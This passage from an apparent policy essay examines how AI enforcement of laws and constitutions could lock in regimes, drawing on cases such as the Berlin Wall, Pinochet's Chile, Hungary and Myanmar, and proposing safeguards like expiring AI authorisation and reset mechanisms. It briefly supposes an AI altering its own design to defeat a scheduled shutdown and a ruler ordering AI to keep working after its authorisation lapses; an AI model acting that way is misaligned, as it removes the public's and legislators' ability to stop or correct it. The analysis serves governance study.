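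But an AI that tolerated illegal breakaways would also have let the Confederacy leave to keep slavery. One difference is that the American colonists had no seats in the British Parliament, whereas the Southern states had seats in Congress and seceded after losing an election they had taken part in. An AI could consider whether the people breaking the law had a fair chance to change it. That would still require a political judgement, and rebels would claim they had no fair chance.

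Even lawful constitutional change may depend on the possibility of revolt. In *Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber gives a common argument for amendment clauses, that revolution becomes more likely when people cannot change a constitution legally. In 1832 Britain's House of Lords let through a major electoral reform after riots and mass protests, and after the king had agreed to create enough new lords to outvote its opponents. If AI forces could put down any revolt, people who benefited from an outdated constitution would have less reason to amend it.

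### Dependable rules in a dictatorship

Filan also pointed out that people might want parts of an authoritarian country to be able to break away. They might likewise want officials to be able to abandon the regime's rules. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, a passport control officer in East Berlin, opened a crossing in the Berlin Wall to a waiting crowd without permission from his superiors. The government had just relaxed its travel rules, but people still had to apply for permission to leave. A border AI that followed those rules would have sent the crowd home.

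In Chile, enforcing a dictator's own rules helped remove him from the presidency. The 1980 constitution, written by General Augusto Pinochet's regime, required a plebiscite on whether he should serve another eight years as president. He lost it in 1988 and left office in 1990. But the constitution also let him command the army until 1998 and created unelected Senate seats, which Chile abolished only in 2005. An AI enforcing this constitution would have made him leave the presidency, but it would also have protected the powers he had reserved for himself and his allies. Most dictators would presumably not write a rule that could remove them if they knew an AI would reliably enforce it.

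### What has ended regimes in the past

Forethought lists four things that have made past regimes unstable. The table considers whether AI could remove each of them.

| | In a dictatorship | In a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign intervention** | Only if the regime dominated the world or joined a world government | The same |
| **Ageing and death** | Partly, because AI enforcers do not age, and better medicine might keep the ruler alive | Partly, because AI judges would not retire, though new generations would still replace old voters |
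| **Technological and social change** | It could stop newly wealthy or organised groups from taking power | Much less, as long as changes in opinion still decide elections |
| **Internal rebellion** | Largely, if loyal AI replaced soldiers and could defeat any crowd | Largely, which would prevent coups but also successful mass resistance |

Other countries can influence a regime without using military force. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. AI might help a regime hide how people live elsewhere, but as long as other countries existed, some news of them would probably get through.

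The evidence on ageing seems to conflict. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, notes that each new leader brought some variation even in North Korea, which tried hard to preserve its system. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

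Both could be right, because a new dictator can change a regime's ideas even if most dictators lose power before they die of old age. Ageing would matter much more if AI had already removed the other dangers. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance each year of losing power in a revolt and a 3% chance of dying. He lasts 7.7 years on average. Without the risk of death, he would last 10 years, only 2.3 more. If AI removed the risk of revolt instead, he would last 33 years on average. Removing both risks could let him rule indefinitely.

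Democracies also depend on people being replaced. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation was compatible with the Fourteenth Amendment. By 1954 every judge had been replaced, and the court held that segregated public schools violated the same amendment, whose wording had not changed. If the court had relied on a stored mind that knew what the amendment's drafters intended, as in MacAskill's proposal, it might have gone on allowing segregated schools, because the Congress that proposed the amendment allowed them in Washington.

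Reinterpretation may help constitutions survive as well as improve. Elkins and colleagues found that, after controlling for other factors, constitutions that let courts review laws were 43% less likely to be replaced each year. They suggest that courts can adapt an old text to new conditions. An AI that always followed the founders' intentions would remove that flexibility, so a country that used one would need an easier way to amend the text.

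### Amendment rules that AI would honour

An amendment procedure can let a country change its rules without breaking them, but a party with enough seats can use it to entrench itself. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. That was more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution, and the party replaced it the following year without needing opposition votes. AI that honoured the procedure would have had to accept the result. *America's Amoral Constitution* similarly argues that a change to the US Constitution is valid if it follows the right procedure, whether or not it is morally right.

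A higher threshold for amendments would make this kind of capture harder but give more power to whoever could block a change. Myanmar's 2008 constitution requires more than 75% of the legislature to approve an amendment and reserves a quarter of the seats for the army. The generals could therefore veto any amendment, and AI that carried out the constitution faithfully would protect their veto.

Dixon and Landau's *Tiered Constitutional Design* describes one compromise, a tiered constitution in which most provisions are fairly easy to change and a few have special protection. Term limits and voting rights would belong in the protected group. So would the amendment procedure, since a ruler could otherwise relax it and then remove the limits. But whoever writes the constitution chooses what to protect. Fiji's 2013 constitution, for example, bars any amendment to its immunity provisions, which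 shield people who took part in the country's coups.

Another safeguard is Norway's procedure, in which one parliament proposes an amendment and a parliament elected later must approve it by two-thirds. A party that wins a single large victory therefore has to face voters again before it can change the constitution. A country could also bar changes to term limits from benefiting the president in office. These safeguards help only if the elections between proposal and approval are fair.

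### Constitutions and enforcers that expire

Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, by which time he estimated that most adults alive at its adoption would have died. Unlike an amendment procedure, an expiry date requires the people who want to keep the old rules, rather than those who want to change them, to win agreement.

James Madison replied that a country might have no government if the old constitution lapsed before people agreed on a new one. That gap would be especially dangerous with AI forces, because they would need instructions on whom to obey in the meantime. If those instructions named the sitting president, he could gain power by blocking every new constitution.

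Letting the AI's authority expire while the constitution stayed in force would be safer. In Britain, Parliament must pass a new act every five years to renew the legal basis for military discipline, a practice that grew out of its distrust of kings with standing armies. A legislature could similarly require a vote every few years to keep AI in the police and army. Forethought suggests that a regime might become very stable gradually, by extending its expected life a few decades at a time. Regular votes would at least give the public a chance to notice this and object.

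A vote on renewing the AI's authorisation would mean little if the country had no other forces and so had to keep its AI running. Whoever controlled the majority in the legislature could also extract concessions by threatening to let the authorisation lapse. And a ruler might tell the AI to keep working after the authorisation expired, so enforcing the expiry would require a technical mechanism that he could not override.

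Formation Research suggests designing AI systems to restart regularly or stop working after a set period. It accepts that this would fail if an AI could alter its own design. Restarting might also make rules harder to change, since Finnveden and colleagues recommend resetting AI to its original state to prevent drift. A reset would help people escape bad rules only if they were free to choose different ones before the AI resumed work.

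### Votes that AI must obey

Rules could also require AI to accept any change that citizens approve in a referendum. This would let voters overrule both the legislature and the founders, but somebody would still decide who could vote, what the question was and who counted the votes.

AI that accepted any official result would have treated Chile's 1980 and 1988 votes alike, although they were run very differently. In 1980, Pinochet's regime held a referendum on its constitution without an electoral register and announced that 67% had voted yes. For the 1988 plebiscite, which Pinochet lost, Chile compiled a register, the opposition had time on television, and opposition volunteers made their own count.

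Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions approved by the public, or by a publicly elected convention, lasted longer than others in democracies but not in autocracies. They think referendums in dictatorships do not confer real legitimacy. AI could be told to honour a vote only if opponents had been free to campaign and independent observers had confirmed the count. A ruler could then try to capture the observers, or claim that a vote he had lost did not meet the conditions.

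Even after citizens voted fairly to repeal an emergency law, a police AI would keep enforcing it until engineers updated the system, whereas human officers can learn of the repeal on their own from the news. A country would need a deadline for updating its AI, and opposition parties would need access to the systems in use to check that engineers had updated them.
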